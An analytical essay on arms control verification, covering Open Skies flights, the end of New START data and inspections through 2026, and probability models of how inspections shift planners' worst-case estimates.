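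A cancelled flight that month shows how hard it was to draw conclusions from a refusal. American officials told the Washington Free Beacon that Russia had called off the flight for reasons unrelated to safety, and one of them took this as a sign that an attack was coming. The Russian foreign ministry said that an American and Czech team had asked to postpone its 14 April arrival by a day and then never turned up, according to TASS's *US stance on Open Skies Treaty non-constructive* (2014). Whoever was to blame, the cancellation did not close the area for long. The following week a team from the same two countries flew along the border with six Russian experts aboard, according to Casey and Holecek's *Czech and American soldiers monitor the Russia-Ukraine border*.

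Supporters of the treaty valued the pictures partly because both sides received copies, which gave the pictures "a high degree of undisputed authenticity", in the words of a paper from BITS (2019), a German research group. A planner who showed a shared picture to a sceptical ally did not have to prove it was genuine. But Russia could accept that a photograph was real and still dispute what it meant. According to Frank, Russian officials cited the 2014 flights as proof of their openness and presented pictures from one of them.

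The flights were better suited to checking whether troops had left. In May Ukraine asked for another flight over Russia, partly to find out whether Russian forces were really withdrawing from the border (TASS, *Ukraine asks Russia for permission to organize an observation flight*, 2014). American analysts had used satellites to answer a similar question in 1989, when they counted Soviet tanks leaving Eastern Europe, but Ukraine did not have those satellites. According to Gressel, Russia later barred Ukrainian aircraft from these flights, so Ukrainian observers flew on Canadian aircraft instead.

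### The only flight of 2018

Members made no routine flights in 2018. Georgia had refused to let Russian observers fly over its territory since 2012, and the dispute kept members from agreeing on flight quotas for the year. In late November, Russian forces attacked Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait, which separates Crimea from Russia. Ukraine's General Staff asked for an extraordinary flight, and an American aircraft flew over Ukraine on 6 December with observers from seven countries, including Germany, France and Ukraine.

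The aircraft did not fly over the places that most worried Ukraine. The Washington Examiner's *US conducts 'Open Skies' overflight of Ukraine, in message to Moscow* reports that a US official confirmed it avoided Crimea and every other contested or Russian-controlled area. UNIAN's *U.S. Air Force extraordinary surveillance flight over Ukraine nowhere near Russian forces* reports that someone who tracked the aircraft's radio signal found it flew south from Kyiv in a teardrop shape and stayed about 20 kilometres from Crimea.

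SWP describes the mission as a way to assess the situation in the area. However, *U.S. Conducts Special Open Skies Flight* (Reif, 2019) reports that the Pentagon said the flight was timed to "reaffirm U.S. commitment to Ukraine and other partner nations". Judging by the route, it was mainly a show of support. That may have been worth doing, but planners could learn little from it about Russian forces.

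### The American complaints

By then many US officials and Republican senators wanted to leave the treaty. They complained that Russia was restricting other countries' flights and learning too much from its own.

In 2014 a Polish aircraft flew back and forth over the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad for hours, and the authorities had to close the airspace to other traffic. Russia then limited flights there to 500 kilometres, although the treaty did not allow a member to change the rules by itself. The Americans said the limit was about half the distance needed to photograph the whole territory, while Russia claimed that a flight could still capture 77 to 98 percent of it.

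These claims imply different assumptions about how wide a strip the cameras could photograph. Kaliningrad covers about 15,000 square kilometres, so an aircraft flying 500 kilometres would have to photograph a strip 30 kilometres wide to capture all of it. The American claim implies a strip about 15 kilometres wide, and the Russian claim implies one 23 to 29 kilometres wide. The difference may partly reflect altitude, since cameras photograph a wider area in less detail when the aircraft flies higher.

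Russia also banned flights within 10 kilometres of its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia. The treaty required aircraft to stay that far from the borders of non-members, and Russia recognized the two regions as independent countries. Western governments did not recognize them, and objected to the ban partly for that reason. SWP thought the ban hardly mattered militarily, because cameras could photograph the strip from outside it.

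A refusal in September 2019 was more relevant to planners. Russia rejected part of an American and Canadian route over Siberia that would have crossed a large military exercise called Tsentr. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Statement on Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* said this prevented "the exact transparency the Treaty is meant to provide". This was the strongest American complaint, because the flight could have checked an exercise while it was happening.

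Secretary of State Mike Pompeo also said that Russia appeared to be using its flights to help target critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe with conventional missiles. In 2017 a Russian aircraft had flown over the Pentagon, the Capitol and the CIA's headquarters. Such flights were legal, and one of Pompeo's officials declined to give details of the alleged misuse. Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, who had run the US Navy's strategic missile programs, told Congress in 2016 that the flights added only incrementally to what Russia learned in other ways.

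Critics of the withdrawal saw a contradiction between this complaint and the administration's claim that the flights were obsolete. Marshall Billingslea, the president's envoy for arms control, had said that anyone could download commercial satellite images "in a matter of seconds". Even if Russia had much worse satellites than the United States, it could download those images too, so it would still have gained little from the flights.

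The allies shared many of the concerns about Russian restrictions, but only Georgia called them a substantial breach of the treaty. Germany, France and other European governments said the treaty was still useful. The Pentagon promised to explore how to give allies more imagery to fill any gaps, but this would have made them more dependent on Washington. Pranay Vaddi, a former State Department official, also warned that officials would need time to make secret images suitable for sharing.

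### The exits

The United States gave notice on 22 May 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, and it left six months later. It had planned 21 flights over Russia that year, the maximum allowed and more than it had ever flown. In February, the head of the Pentagon agency that organized the flights had told Congress that it would be the busiest season ever. He had an interest in defending his agency's work, but the plan suggests that parts of the US government thought the flights were worthwhile.

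After the United States left, Russia could no longer fly over American territory, but it had made more than 87 percent of its flights over Europe and Canada. Russian officials feared that NATO allies would pass pictures of Russia to the United States, even though the treaty prohibited it. In January 2021 Russia announced that it would leave too, saying that the American exit had destroyed "the balance of interests" behind the treaty, according to The Aviationist's *With Moscow Leaving Open Skies Treaty, Russia’s Tu-214ON Flies New Domestic Observation* (2021). It left that December. Russia evidently cared more about equal treatment with the United States than about keeping its view of Europe, probably in part because it had satellites.

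If the flights had reassured planners, some members should have prepared for a worse threat after losing them. In *Turbulence in arms control*, Lavikainen (2020) warned that European countries would lose an important source of intelligence if Russia left. But SWP and Frank, who both saw considerable value in the treaty, name no defence plan, deployment or budget that depended on it. Even if a country changed its plans after December 2021, it would be hard to attribute the change to the lost flights, because Russia invaded Ukraine two months later.

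### Commercial pictures of the build-up

By then, companies were selling satellite pictures with a resolution of 25 centimetres, slightly sharper than the treaty allowed for aircraft cameras, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Aircraft could still fly below the clouds and photograph a long route in one mission. But a country without satellites could now buy pictures of Russian bases without giving Russia notice or accepting Russian flights in return.

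In 2014 NATO used a commercial satellite picture to show the public Russian artillery near Ukraine. In late 2021 and early 2022, news organizations around the world published the American company Maxar's satellite pictures of Russian armour and field camps near the border, so anyone could see much of the build-up without a treaty flight.

Vaddi predicted in 2020 that opponents would call commercial pictures "unofficial, doctored, biased". Shared treaty photographs, taken from an aircraft with Russian officers aboard, would have been harder to dismiss. But Russia's main public argument in the winter before the invasion was that it could move troops as it liked on its own territory and had no plans to attack. The photographs would not have shown planners what Russia would do with those troops. France and the United States agreed that the tanks were there and still disagreed about how likely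 an invasion was.

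## What happened when New START inspections and data stopped

Planners lost little information when the Open Skies flights ended, because commercial satellites could take similar pictures. But satellites can't show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, so the breakdown of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, is better evidence of how planners respond when disclosure stops. Inspections halted in 2020, Russia stopped sending data in 2023, and the limits expired in February 2026. For the last three years of the treaty, both governments said they were keeping to limits that neither could properly check, which makes it possible to separate the effects of losing the information from those of losing the limits.

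US officials became a little less sure about Russia's warheads during those years. They also prepared to deploy more US warheads, but the reasons they gave had little to do with the missing data.

### What the two sides showed each other

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, and it took effect in February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not.

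The 1991 START treaty assigned a warhead count to each type of missile, so anyone who could count the missiles could work out the total. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that New START instead counted the warheads each missile actually carried. This was more accurate but harder to verify, since a missile with one warhead can look the same from outside as a missile with several.

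Under New START, each missile and bomber had a unique identifier, and each government notified the other when one moved or changed status, for example by going into storage. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group, counts more than 25,000 notifications over the treaty's life, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no* (2026). Twice a year, the governments also exchanged their warhead totals and the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base.

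Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year, modeled on the INF Treaty's short-notice inspections. On up to ten of these visits, the hosts declared how many warheads were on each deployed missile at the base, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. Dodge (2023), in *On Arms Control and Why New START's Suspension Does Not Really Matter*, objects that the Americans could sample only 2 to 3 percent of Russia's forces a year.

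A random sample of ten missiles can catch large-scale cheating but will often miss a small violation. Suppose Russia had secretly added two warheads to each of 100 missiles, out of roughly 500. Inspectors who checked ten at random would miss all of the altered missiles only about 11 percent of the time. If Russia had altered just 25 missiles, they would miss them all about 60 percent of the time.

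### Chilton's warning

In July 2010 General Kevin Chilton, who was responsible for planning nuclear operations as head of US Strategic Command, asked senators to approve New START. Without its verification rules, he wrote in his *Statement of General Kevin P. Chilton* (2010), planners would be "left to use worst-case analyses regarding our own force requirements". He expected that without the rules, planners' hedging would become more complex and expensive, and intelligence agencies would have to devote more of their scarce collectors and analysts to Russia.

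Chilton was arguing for ratification, so he had a reason to make the alternative sound bad. His wording also softened within about five weeks. *Consequences of Failure of New START to Enter into Force* (2010), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, quotes him saying in June that the United States would rapidly "lose insight" into Russian forces. In July he said it would lose only "some of our insight". The Council for a Livable World, which supported the treaty, quotes another remark from June, in which he warned that the Russians would be unconstrained and that the Americans would also have no insight into what they were doing. He was predicting the effect of losing the limits and the insight at the same time, but the two losses came three years apart.

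### Inspections stop, then data

The United States and Russia paused inspections in March 2020 because of the coronavirus, according to NBC News' *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms control treaty*. In August 2022 Russia formally closed its sites to American inspectors. Its foreign ministry said that Western sanctions prevented Russian inspectors from working in the United States, because they could not fly there, had trouble getting transit visas and could not easily pay for services, according to TASS's *FACTBOX*.

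Russia kept sending data and notifications, however. On 1 September 2022 it declared 540 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,549 deployed warheads, and 759 launchers and bombers in all, according to *United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*. In 2018 it had declared 1,444 warheads. Russia was now one warhead below the limit, so even a tiny error in an American estimate could make compliance look like a violation. The true number also changed over time, because none of a submarine's warheads count while it is in long maintenance.

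In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START and demanded that Washington stop supporting Ukraine. Russia sent no more data or notifications after February 28. The United States stopped sending its own data in March and its notifications in June. Between those two steps, it published its overall totals. Teasdale (2023) welcomed the release in *U.S. Release of Nuclear Data Promotes New START Transparency Amid Nuclear Tension* because it made it harder for Moscow to blame Washington for the treaty's decline.

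The State Department had to tell Congress every year whether Russia was complying with New START. This section takes the department's findings for 2024 from its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), and its findings for other years from Air & Space Forces Magazine and the Arms Control Association's *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks*.

| Year | What Russia supplied | US conclusion about Russia's deployed warheads |
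|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Data and notifications, but no inspections | Probably under the limit at the end of the year; any earlier excess was not militarily significant |
| 2023 | Nothing after February | Probably did not exceed the limit |
| 2024 | Nothing | No large-scale excess ("high confidence"); may have exceeded the limit by a small number at times |

The wording for 2024 shows the most concern of the three, but the change is slight. The department had already allowed for a small excess in 2022, when Russia was still sending data. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that the 2024 finding came from satellites and other national technical means. If analysts saw signs of extra warheads that year, the estimate rose because of new evidence rather than missing evidence. The public text gives no details of what they saw, and further findings are in a classified annex.

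None of these is a worst-case estimate. After almost two years without data, officials were confident that Russia had not started filling its missiles with spare warheads. A planner assuming the worst could have supposed that this began in March 2023. Officials also judged that Russia's violations did not threaten US security. The State Department conceded that even full inspections and data would not have removed all uncertainty about the exact number, though it called them "uniquely valuable".

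The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank critical of New START, thought the officials were far too relaxed. It dismissed their assessment for 2022 as "little more than wishful thinking" (2023) and later complained of "implausibly confident proclamations" (2025). The administration wanted to keep the treaty alive, so it had a reason to play down a violation. But it also refused to certify that Russia was complying, which one would not expect if it were simply protecting the treaty.

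### How far the uncertainty can grow

Experts mostly agree about what satellites can do. The Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023) judged that each side could probably count the other's missiles, launchers and bombers with fairly high confidence using its own sensors, but would become less sure about warheads over time. The State Department warned in 2023 that its confidence would "diminish over time" if Russia kept ignoring the verification rules, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance between*.

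There is a good case for relying more on satellites to monitor launchers. One of the FAS researchers and Igor Morić of Princeton have proposed a future agreement that governments would verify by remote sensing, which could count fixed and mobile launchers and track bombers. This might work well for a treaty that limited launchers, but it would not replace the inspectors who counted warheads.

Planners can still estimate a maximum number of warheads by counting launchers. FAS estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. Adding these to the last declared total gives roughly 2,150 to 2,250, not including extra weapons for bombers. To go much higher, Russia would need more missiles and launchers, which satellites would have a fair chance of finding. The worst case for Russian missiles is therefore serious but limited, unlike the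 DIA's estimate of SS-20s, which depended on spare missiles that satellites could not count.

Reaching that ceiling would also take time. FAS expects the United States would need many months to load its submarines, because each would have to return to port, and thinks Russia faces similar constraints. A planner could therefore be fairly sure of the number a few weeks after the last declaration, but much less sure after a few years. The 2024 assessment may have come too early to show the full effect of losing the data.

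The public will find it hard to see whether confidence falls further. The Senate had required the annual compliance reports as a condition of approving New START. That requirement expired with the treaty, as did the yearly certification that American satellites and other sensors were good enough to monitor Russia, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Has Expired. Congress’s Oversight Tools Shouldn’t*.

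Dodge and her colleagues at the National Institute for Public Policy called New START's verification the weakest since the SALT II treaty of 1979, so in their view planners lost little when it stopped. Ten missiles a year is a small sample, but inspectors used each one to test a declaration that covered the whole force, and thousands of notifications let analysts check whether the declarations were consistent. When a missile's identifier matched its declared location, inspectors also had more reason to trust the records for missiles they had not inspected.

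Outside estimates show no sign of a large Russian increase either. Experts put the number of deployed strategic warheads at about 1,700 on each side, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections*. This is above the treaty's limit but does not imply cheating, because New START counted each bomber as one warhead, while the experts count the weapons kept at bomber bases. FAS's February 2026 estimate for the United States, translated into Russian in Topwar's *Ядерный арсенал США, 2026 год*, includes 1,370 warheads on missiles and 300 at bomber bases, for a total of 1,670. Two years earlier, the US government had reported 1,419 under the treaty's rules. Outside estimates of Russia's force relied on its declarations for years, so they are not a fully independent check.

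### Preparing to load more warheads

Chilton had predicted worst-case analysis of America's own force requirements, so U.S. deployment plans are a better test of his warning than U.S. beliefs about Russia. Some officials and experts began calling for more warheads after the data stopped. In late 2023 a bipartisan congressional commission recommended a range of options for expanding the arsenal. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, who then held Chilton's old job, told senators that the country should seriously consider what it would take to put several warheads back on each land-based missile, according to The War Zone's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean for America’s*.

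In June 2024 Pranay Vaddi, then the senior arms control official on President Biden's National Security Council staff, said the United States might need a larger deployed force in the coming years unless the trajectory of its adversaries' arsenals changed. But the administration did not order an increase in the nuclear strategy it issued that year.

The clearest preparation came in July 2025, when Congress provided $62 million to reopen submarine launch tubes that the Navy had closed to comply with the treaty. The work could not begin until after 1 March 2026, less than a month after the treaty's limits were due to expire. This delay would be hard to explain if the missing data had been the main concern, so Congress was evidently planning for the end of the limits.

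FAS describes what else the United States could do:

| US force | Possible increase in deployed warheads | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | up to 400 | would need significant time and money |
| Submarine missiles | 400–500 realistically, 800–900 at most | many months |
| Bombers | up to 800 | days or weeks for weapons already at the bases |

These estimates describe what is physically possible, not what is planned. Loading every submarine missile to the maximum would leave a president with fewer options for a limited strike, because a crew cannot launch only some of a missile's warheads. Developments Today's *Post-Treaty Nuclear Posture Shift* reports that Air Force Global Strike Command has confirmed it could return nuclear weapons to all 76 of its B-52s and put multiple warheads on its land-based missiles if the president ordered it.

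### China

China's build-up explains these preparations better than the loss of Russian data does. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 warheads in 2024 and would have over 1,000 by 2030, according to the Washington Examiner's *US-Russia nuclear treaty to expire as attention turns to China’s expanding arsenal*. American planners had sized their force mainly to deter Russia and now expected to have to deter two large nuclear powers at once.

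Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told a conference in Geneva in February 2026 that extending New START would not have benefited the United States even if it had been legally possible. His two main reasons were China's growing arsenal and Russia's short-range nuclear weapons. New START covered neither, so both objections would have applied even if Russia had allowed inspections until the treaty expired.

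The Atlantic Council's *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START* argues for about 2,400 deployed warheads in the near term, so that the United States can deter several adversaries. Others reply that the United States already has enough, citing a 2013 assessment that the force could shrink by up to a third, which they say leaves room to deal with China. Neither argument depends on whether Russia has 1,549 warheads or 1,600.

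American planners seem to apply something like worst-case analysis to China. Charles Richard, another former head of Strategic Command, told senators that he used to take any intelligence assessment of China's military strength and "double it or triple it". He also halved the agencies' estimate of how long China would take to get there. China's secrecy may explain these adjustments, since it has never given the United States a New START-style declaration of its forces, and officials allowed for an excess of only "a small number" in Russia's case.

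The comparison is weaker than it looks, however. Richard said his rule had held up since he retired. If he is right, he was correcting for agencies that kept underestimating a fast-growing force, which is different from assuming the worst. Russia's force, by contrast, had been close to a known limit for years. Fifty years of treaties had probably also taught American analysts much more about how Russia bases and operates its missiles, and they still had that knowledge after 2023.

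Data about Russia could still affect how the United States responds to China. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, told senators that facing China's build-up and a rapid Russian increase at the same time would harm national security, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. She wanted to keep the limits for another year and said this would not interfere with any U.S. steps to respond to China (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *With New START Set to Expire, Experts Foresee a New Era of*). A planner who could be sure of the size of Russia's force would not have to add a margin for Russia on top of whatever China seemed to require.

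### Moscow's doubts about American numbers

Russia had complained about the American count long before it stopped sharing its own data. In 2018 the United States declared that it had met the treaty's limits, but it left out 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52 bombers because it had converted them so they could no longer launch or carry nuclear weapons. Moscow called this illegitimate, according to Sputnik's *The New START Treaty* (2026).

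The 56 tubes were four on each of 14 submarines, the same tubes that Congress paid to reopen in 2025. Russian officials who refused to treat them as permanently closed therefore had a point. An inspector could confirm that the Navy had disabled a tube, but not that it would stay disabled. (FAS expects the reopening to meet considerable internal opposition and to take months or years.)

Russia has similar worries about the American reserve of warheads. In July 2026 Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, blamed the treaty's expiry on Washington's declared readiness to use this reserve capacity, according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and Gatilov left out Russia's own suspension. But American officials talk openly about the reserve, and knowing about it does little to reassure a Russian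 planner.

### After the limits expired

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year, without verification. Donald Trump called it a good idea but never formally replied. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, Trump said it had been badly negotiated and that he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized" one. American and Russian negotiators in Abu Dhabi had reportedly discussed observing the limits informally for six months. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Kremlin confirmed the discussions but American officials did not.

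Neither government's first public statements suggested that it was rushing to load warheads. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did, and that he had reason to believe Washington was in no hurry to exceed them. He said this although Russia had received no American notifications for more than two and a half years. His statement was diplomacy and may not reflect what the General Staff assumed, but it was the opposite of a worst-case assumption. DiNanno said only that the United States had warheads in reserve and could use them if the president ordered it.

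Much like Chilton sixteen years earlier, FAS expected planners in both countries to rely more on worst-case scenarios now that the limits and the data were gone. It noted that both governments had designed their modernization programs assuming that neither would exceed the New START limits. For three years planners could keep that assumption without Russian data, because both sides still said they respected the limits. After February 2026 the assumption depended on informal promises that either government could drop without breaking a treaty.

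Six months after the treaty expired, the United States and Russia still had no dialogue on the subject, and Moscow saw no point in making further proposals, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). If Washington does load more warheads, it will be much harder than in 2024 to tell how much the missing data contributed to that decision.

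## When disclosure lowered the worst case and when it did not

The data exchange under the CFE treaty was the only agreed disclosure that clearly helped to lower an American estimate. The table compares it with the other cases and with the missile gap, where the information came from American satellites.

| Case | What the other side showed | Could anyone check it? | Estimate | Planning scenario | Forces |
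|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap, 1961 | Nothing | – | Fell sharply | No change | Little change |
| SS-20s, 1987–91 | Numbers and sites | Yes, at listed sites | CIA and State Department went up, DIA did not move | No known change | Both sides scrapped missiles because the treaty required it |
| Sary Shagan laser, 1989 | One laser building | One short visit | No change | No known change | No known change |
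| Soviet biological institutes, 1991 | Parts of four institutes | Partly | Suspicion grew | No known change | No known change |
| Soviet withdrawals, 1988–90 | Announced cuts | Yes, through American monitoring | Warning time grew to 40–50 days | NATO dropped the two-week attack | Fell, mostly because of the cuts and the Pact's collapse |
| CFE data, 1990 | Weapons by unit and place | Not by inspectors until 1992 | Fell within months | Already changing | Already falling |
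| Exercise notices, from 1987 | Dates, places and troop numbers | Up to three inspections a year in each country | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Open Skies flights, from 2002 | Territory, from the air | Yes, members could buy the same pictures | No known change | No known change | No known change |
| End of New START data, 2023 | Nothing after February | Launchers yes, warheads poorly | Slightly less certain | Two large nuclear rivals, because of China | Preparations to add warheads, mostly because of China and the end of the limits |

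A disclosure can lower a worst-case estimate only if analysts lack the information, have some way of testing it, and find it reassuring. Nobody doubted that the Open Skies pictures were real, but the United States already had better ones. American analysts lowered their CFE estimate before any inspector could visit, because the Soviet figures gave them something to test. The findings from the tour of the Soviet biological institutes were not reassuring.

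### What a clean inspection is worth

Some invented numbers show why one inspection can persuade a planner while another leaves him almost unmoved. Suppose a rival declares a stock of missiles, and the planner gives even odds to two possibilities: the declaration is complete, or the rival is hiding a larger stock. The declaration alone should not change those odds, because a rival with something to hide would declare the same number. An inspection can change them, by an amount that depends on how likely the inspectors were to find a hidden stock if there was one:

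*chance of a hidden stock after a clean inspection = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]*

Here *p* is the chance the planner gave to a hidden stock before the inspection, and *d* is the chance that inspectors would find it if it existed. If *p* is 50 percent, *d* is 60 percent and inspectors find nothing, the probability of a hidden stock falls to about 29 percent. If *d* is only 10 percent, it falls to 47 percent. For SS-20s hidden away from the listed sites, *d* was close to zero however carefully inspectors counted at the sites they could enter.

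The planner's starting point matters just as much. After the inspection with a 60 percent chance of success, a planner who began at 20 percent ends at 9 percent, and one who began at 90 percent ends at 78 percent. Both have responded correctly to the evidence, but the gap between them has narrowed only from 70 percentage points to 69.

Nelson warns that such probabilities, even when analysts have them, may be artificial or subjective. Nobody could have established the right starting odds for a hidden SS-20 force. The formula is therefore more useful for checking an argument than for forecasting. For example, an official who claims that a clean inspection changed nothing implies either that the inspectors had no real chance of finding anything or that he was already certain.

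### How many sites to visit

When inspectors choose sites at random, their chance of finding at least one violation is

*1 − C(N − k, n) ÷ C(N, n)*

where *N* is the number of sites, *k* is the number hiding something, *n* is the number that inspectors visit, and *C(a, b)* is the number of ways to choose *b* sites from *a*. With 5 of 100 sites hiding something, 20 inspections find at least one of them about 68 percent of the time. The next table, also illustrative, combines this formula with the previous one. It again starts from even odds that the rival is cheating.

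| Inspections of 100 sites | Chance of a find if 5 sites hide something | Chance of cheating after no find | Chance of a find if 1 site hides something | Chance of cheating after no find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 37% | 10% | 47% |
| 20 | 68% | 24% | 20% | 44% |
| 40 | 93% | 7% | 40% | 38% |

A cheat does better by putting everything in one place, at least against random visits. (The risk is that a single large store may be easier for a satellite to photograph or a defector to describe.)

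The formula also assumes that inspectors recognize any violation they see. If they had only a 50 percent chance of recognizing one, 20 visits would uncover at least one of the five sites 41 percent of the time instead of 68 percent. More visits can make up for inspectors who sometimes miss a violation, but not for dual-purpose equipment like the fermenters at the biological laboratories.

### Why a planner may still prepare for the 29 percent

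A planner who accepts that a hidden stock is unlikely may still buy forces to meet it. Suppose that preparing for a stock that does not exist costs *O*, and failing to prepare for one that does exist costs *U*. Preparing is then the better bet whenever the chance of a hidden stock is above

*O ÷ (O + U)*

If there is a 29 percent chance that the stock exists, a planner should prepare for it when underestimating the rival would do more than two and a half times as much harm as overestimating it. If underestimating would do ten times as much harm, he should keep preparing until the chance falls below about 9 percent. Starting from even odds, getting below that level takes three clean inspections in a row if each has a 60 percent chance of finding the stock, and 22 if each has a 10 percent chance. These counts assume that each inspection has an independent chance of finding the stock, which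 is false if the stock is somewhere inspectors never go.

This helps explain why forces can stay the same when an estimate falls, as McNamara's missile program largely did in 1961. But the argument depends on how much harm each kind of error does. An overestimate does much more harm if it prompts the rival to build more weapons. If overestimating does half as much harm as underestimating, the threshold for preparing rises to 33 percent, and the planner who puts the worst case at 29 percent should stop preparing for it.

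Governments can also compromise by keeping a small force that can grow on warning, as NATO chose to do in 1991. This is a fairly cheap way to insure against an unlikely attack, provided governments trust the warning and act on it.

### Why organizations discount good news

Defence ministries and intelligence agencies have further reasons to be slow to accept reassurance. After an attack, people can easily blame an analyst who missed the threat. Exaggeration is harder to detect, because when no attack comes, people can credit the extra forces with preventing it. Reassuring evidence can also threaten a budget, as it did for the Pentagon's anti-satellite work and for Ken Alibek's superiors in the Soviet biological program.

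Some of this caution is reasonable. *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control* (Krass, 1996) lists complacency among the risks of an agreement, along with undetected cheating and lost secrets. An official who fears complacency has a reason to play down a reassuring report even if he believes it. A reassuring report also does not settle the matter permanently. *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) describes rivals as reassessing the military balance from when they first consider an agreement through its implementation. Institutions can also favor reassuring assessments, as the reported pressure on the DIA over the SS-20s suggests.

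Iraq is the clearest example of an agency learning to disregard an absence of evidence. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid the extent of its nuclear program from the United States. For years afterward it concealed parts of that program and most of its biological weapons program, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) reports that US intelligence concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. The agencies thought Iraq was so good at hiding its programs that they did not expect to find direct evidence.

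In the formula, the agencies had set *d* close to zero, so no number of searches that found nothing could reassure them. This was understandable given their earlier mistakes. But Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. After the United States invaded in 2003, its investigators could search the whole country, a more thorough test than most overestimates get, and they found no such weapons.

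### What else inspectors might learn

Senior US officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign of guilt. Some intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam might also fear for his own safety, and the political scientists Coe and Vaynman think this was the main reason for the obstruction. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. To verify that Iraq had disarmed, inspectors needed to enter Saddam's palaces and question his Special Security Office, which guarded him and had concealed the weapons programs. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with his security, and captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing the danger.

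Coe and Vaynman build a general theory from this problem. A government will sign an arms control agreement only if monitoring can prove that its rival is complying. The rival will sign only if monitoring does not reveal so much that the rival becomes easier to attack or outbuild. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely show, no agreement is possible.

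They put the first requirement into a formula. Leaving out the discount on future gains, a state will not cheat if

*[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k*

The right side is a cheater's expected gain: the chance *λ* that a secret weapons program succeeds in a given period, times the value *G* of the new weapons, minus the program's cost *k*. The left side is the cheater's expected loss. *S* is the largest reward the other party could offer for keeping to the agreement. The cheater loses *S* if the program succeeds, because the new weapons then become known, or if monitors detect the program first, which they do with probability *τ*.

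Suppose *S* is 20, *G* is 100 and *k* is 1. Monitors must be able to detect a secret program at least 39 percent of the time for a slower weapon, where the program has a 10 percent chance of success, and at least 94 percent of the time for a faster one, where it has a 20 percent chance. If the state thinks that any monitoring with more than a 60 percent chance of detection would expose too many of its other secrets, the two sides can reach an agreement on the slower weapon but not on the faster one. If inspections did not expose other secrets, the two sides could always agree, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could make the inspections stricter.

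The theory fits the period between the two world wars well. The great powers agreed to limit large warships without inspections, since a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide. They failed to limit aircraft and armies. Factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, so only intrusive inspections would have been convincing. The British Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Ministers also feared that if France saw "the nakedness of the land", it would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that such technology is also hard to limit because states do not want to give up its valuable civilian uses.

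Coe and Vaynman use the INF Treaty as their example of the trade-off becoming milder. American negotiators had limited their demands, and Soviet political leaders decided that their generals had resisted inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. But the factories and their secrets had changed little. The biggest change was that political leaders, rather than generals, were judging the danger, which makes the trade-off hard to separate from politics.

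Earlier scholars treated domestic politics as the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that politics is difficult only because the trade-off is usually severe, so each government refuses the intrusive monitoring that would satisfy the other side's hawks. That seems too strong, because a hawk who already sees a 90 percent chance of hidden weapons might still object to an agreement with quite good inspections.

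Coe and Vaynman's claim about Iraq is also open to challenge. They argue that a permanent and very intrusive inspection system would have satisfied Washington and prevented the war. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro held that inspectors could not have proved that Iraq had no program. Coe and Vaynman answer that American investigators searched the country thoroughly after the invasion, at modest cost. But those investigators had the backing of an occupying army, and Saddam was no longer in power to refuse their demands.

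It is also hard to say how much inspections gave away. Krass reported that the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, had difficulty finding any overall comparison of the secrets gained and lost through on-site inspections. He doubted that one existed. A government might therefore refuse inspections because of a danger nobody has measured, or accept them without knowing how much they would reveal. The case study *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) is more optimistic than Coe and Vaynman and concludes that nuclear negotiators successfully managed the problems they faced.

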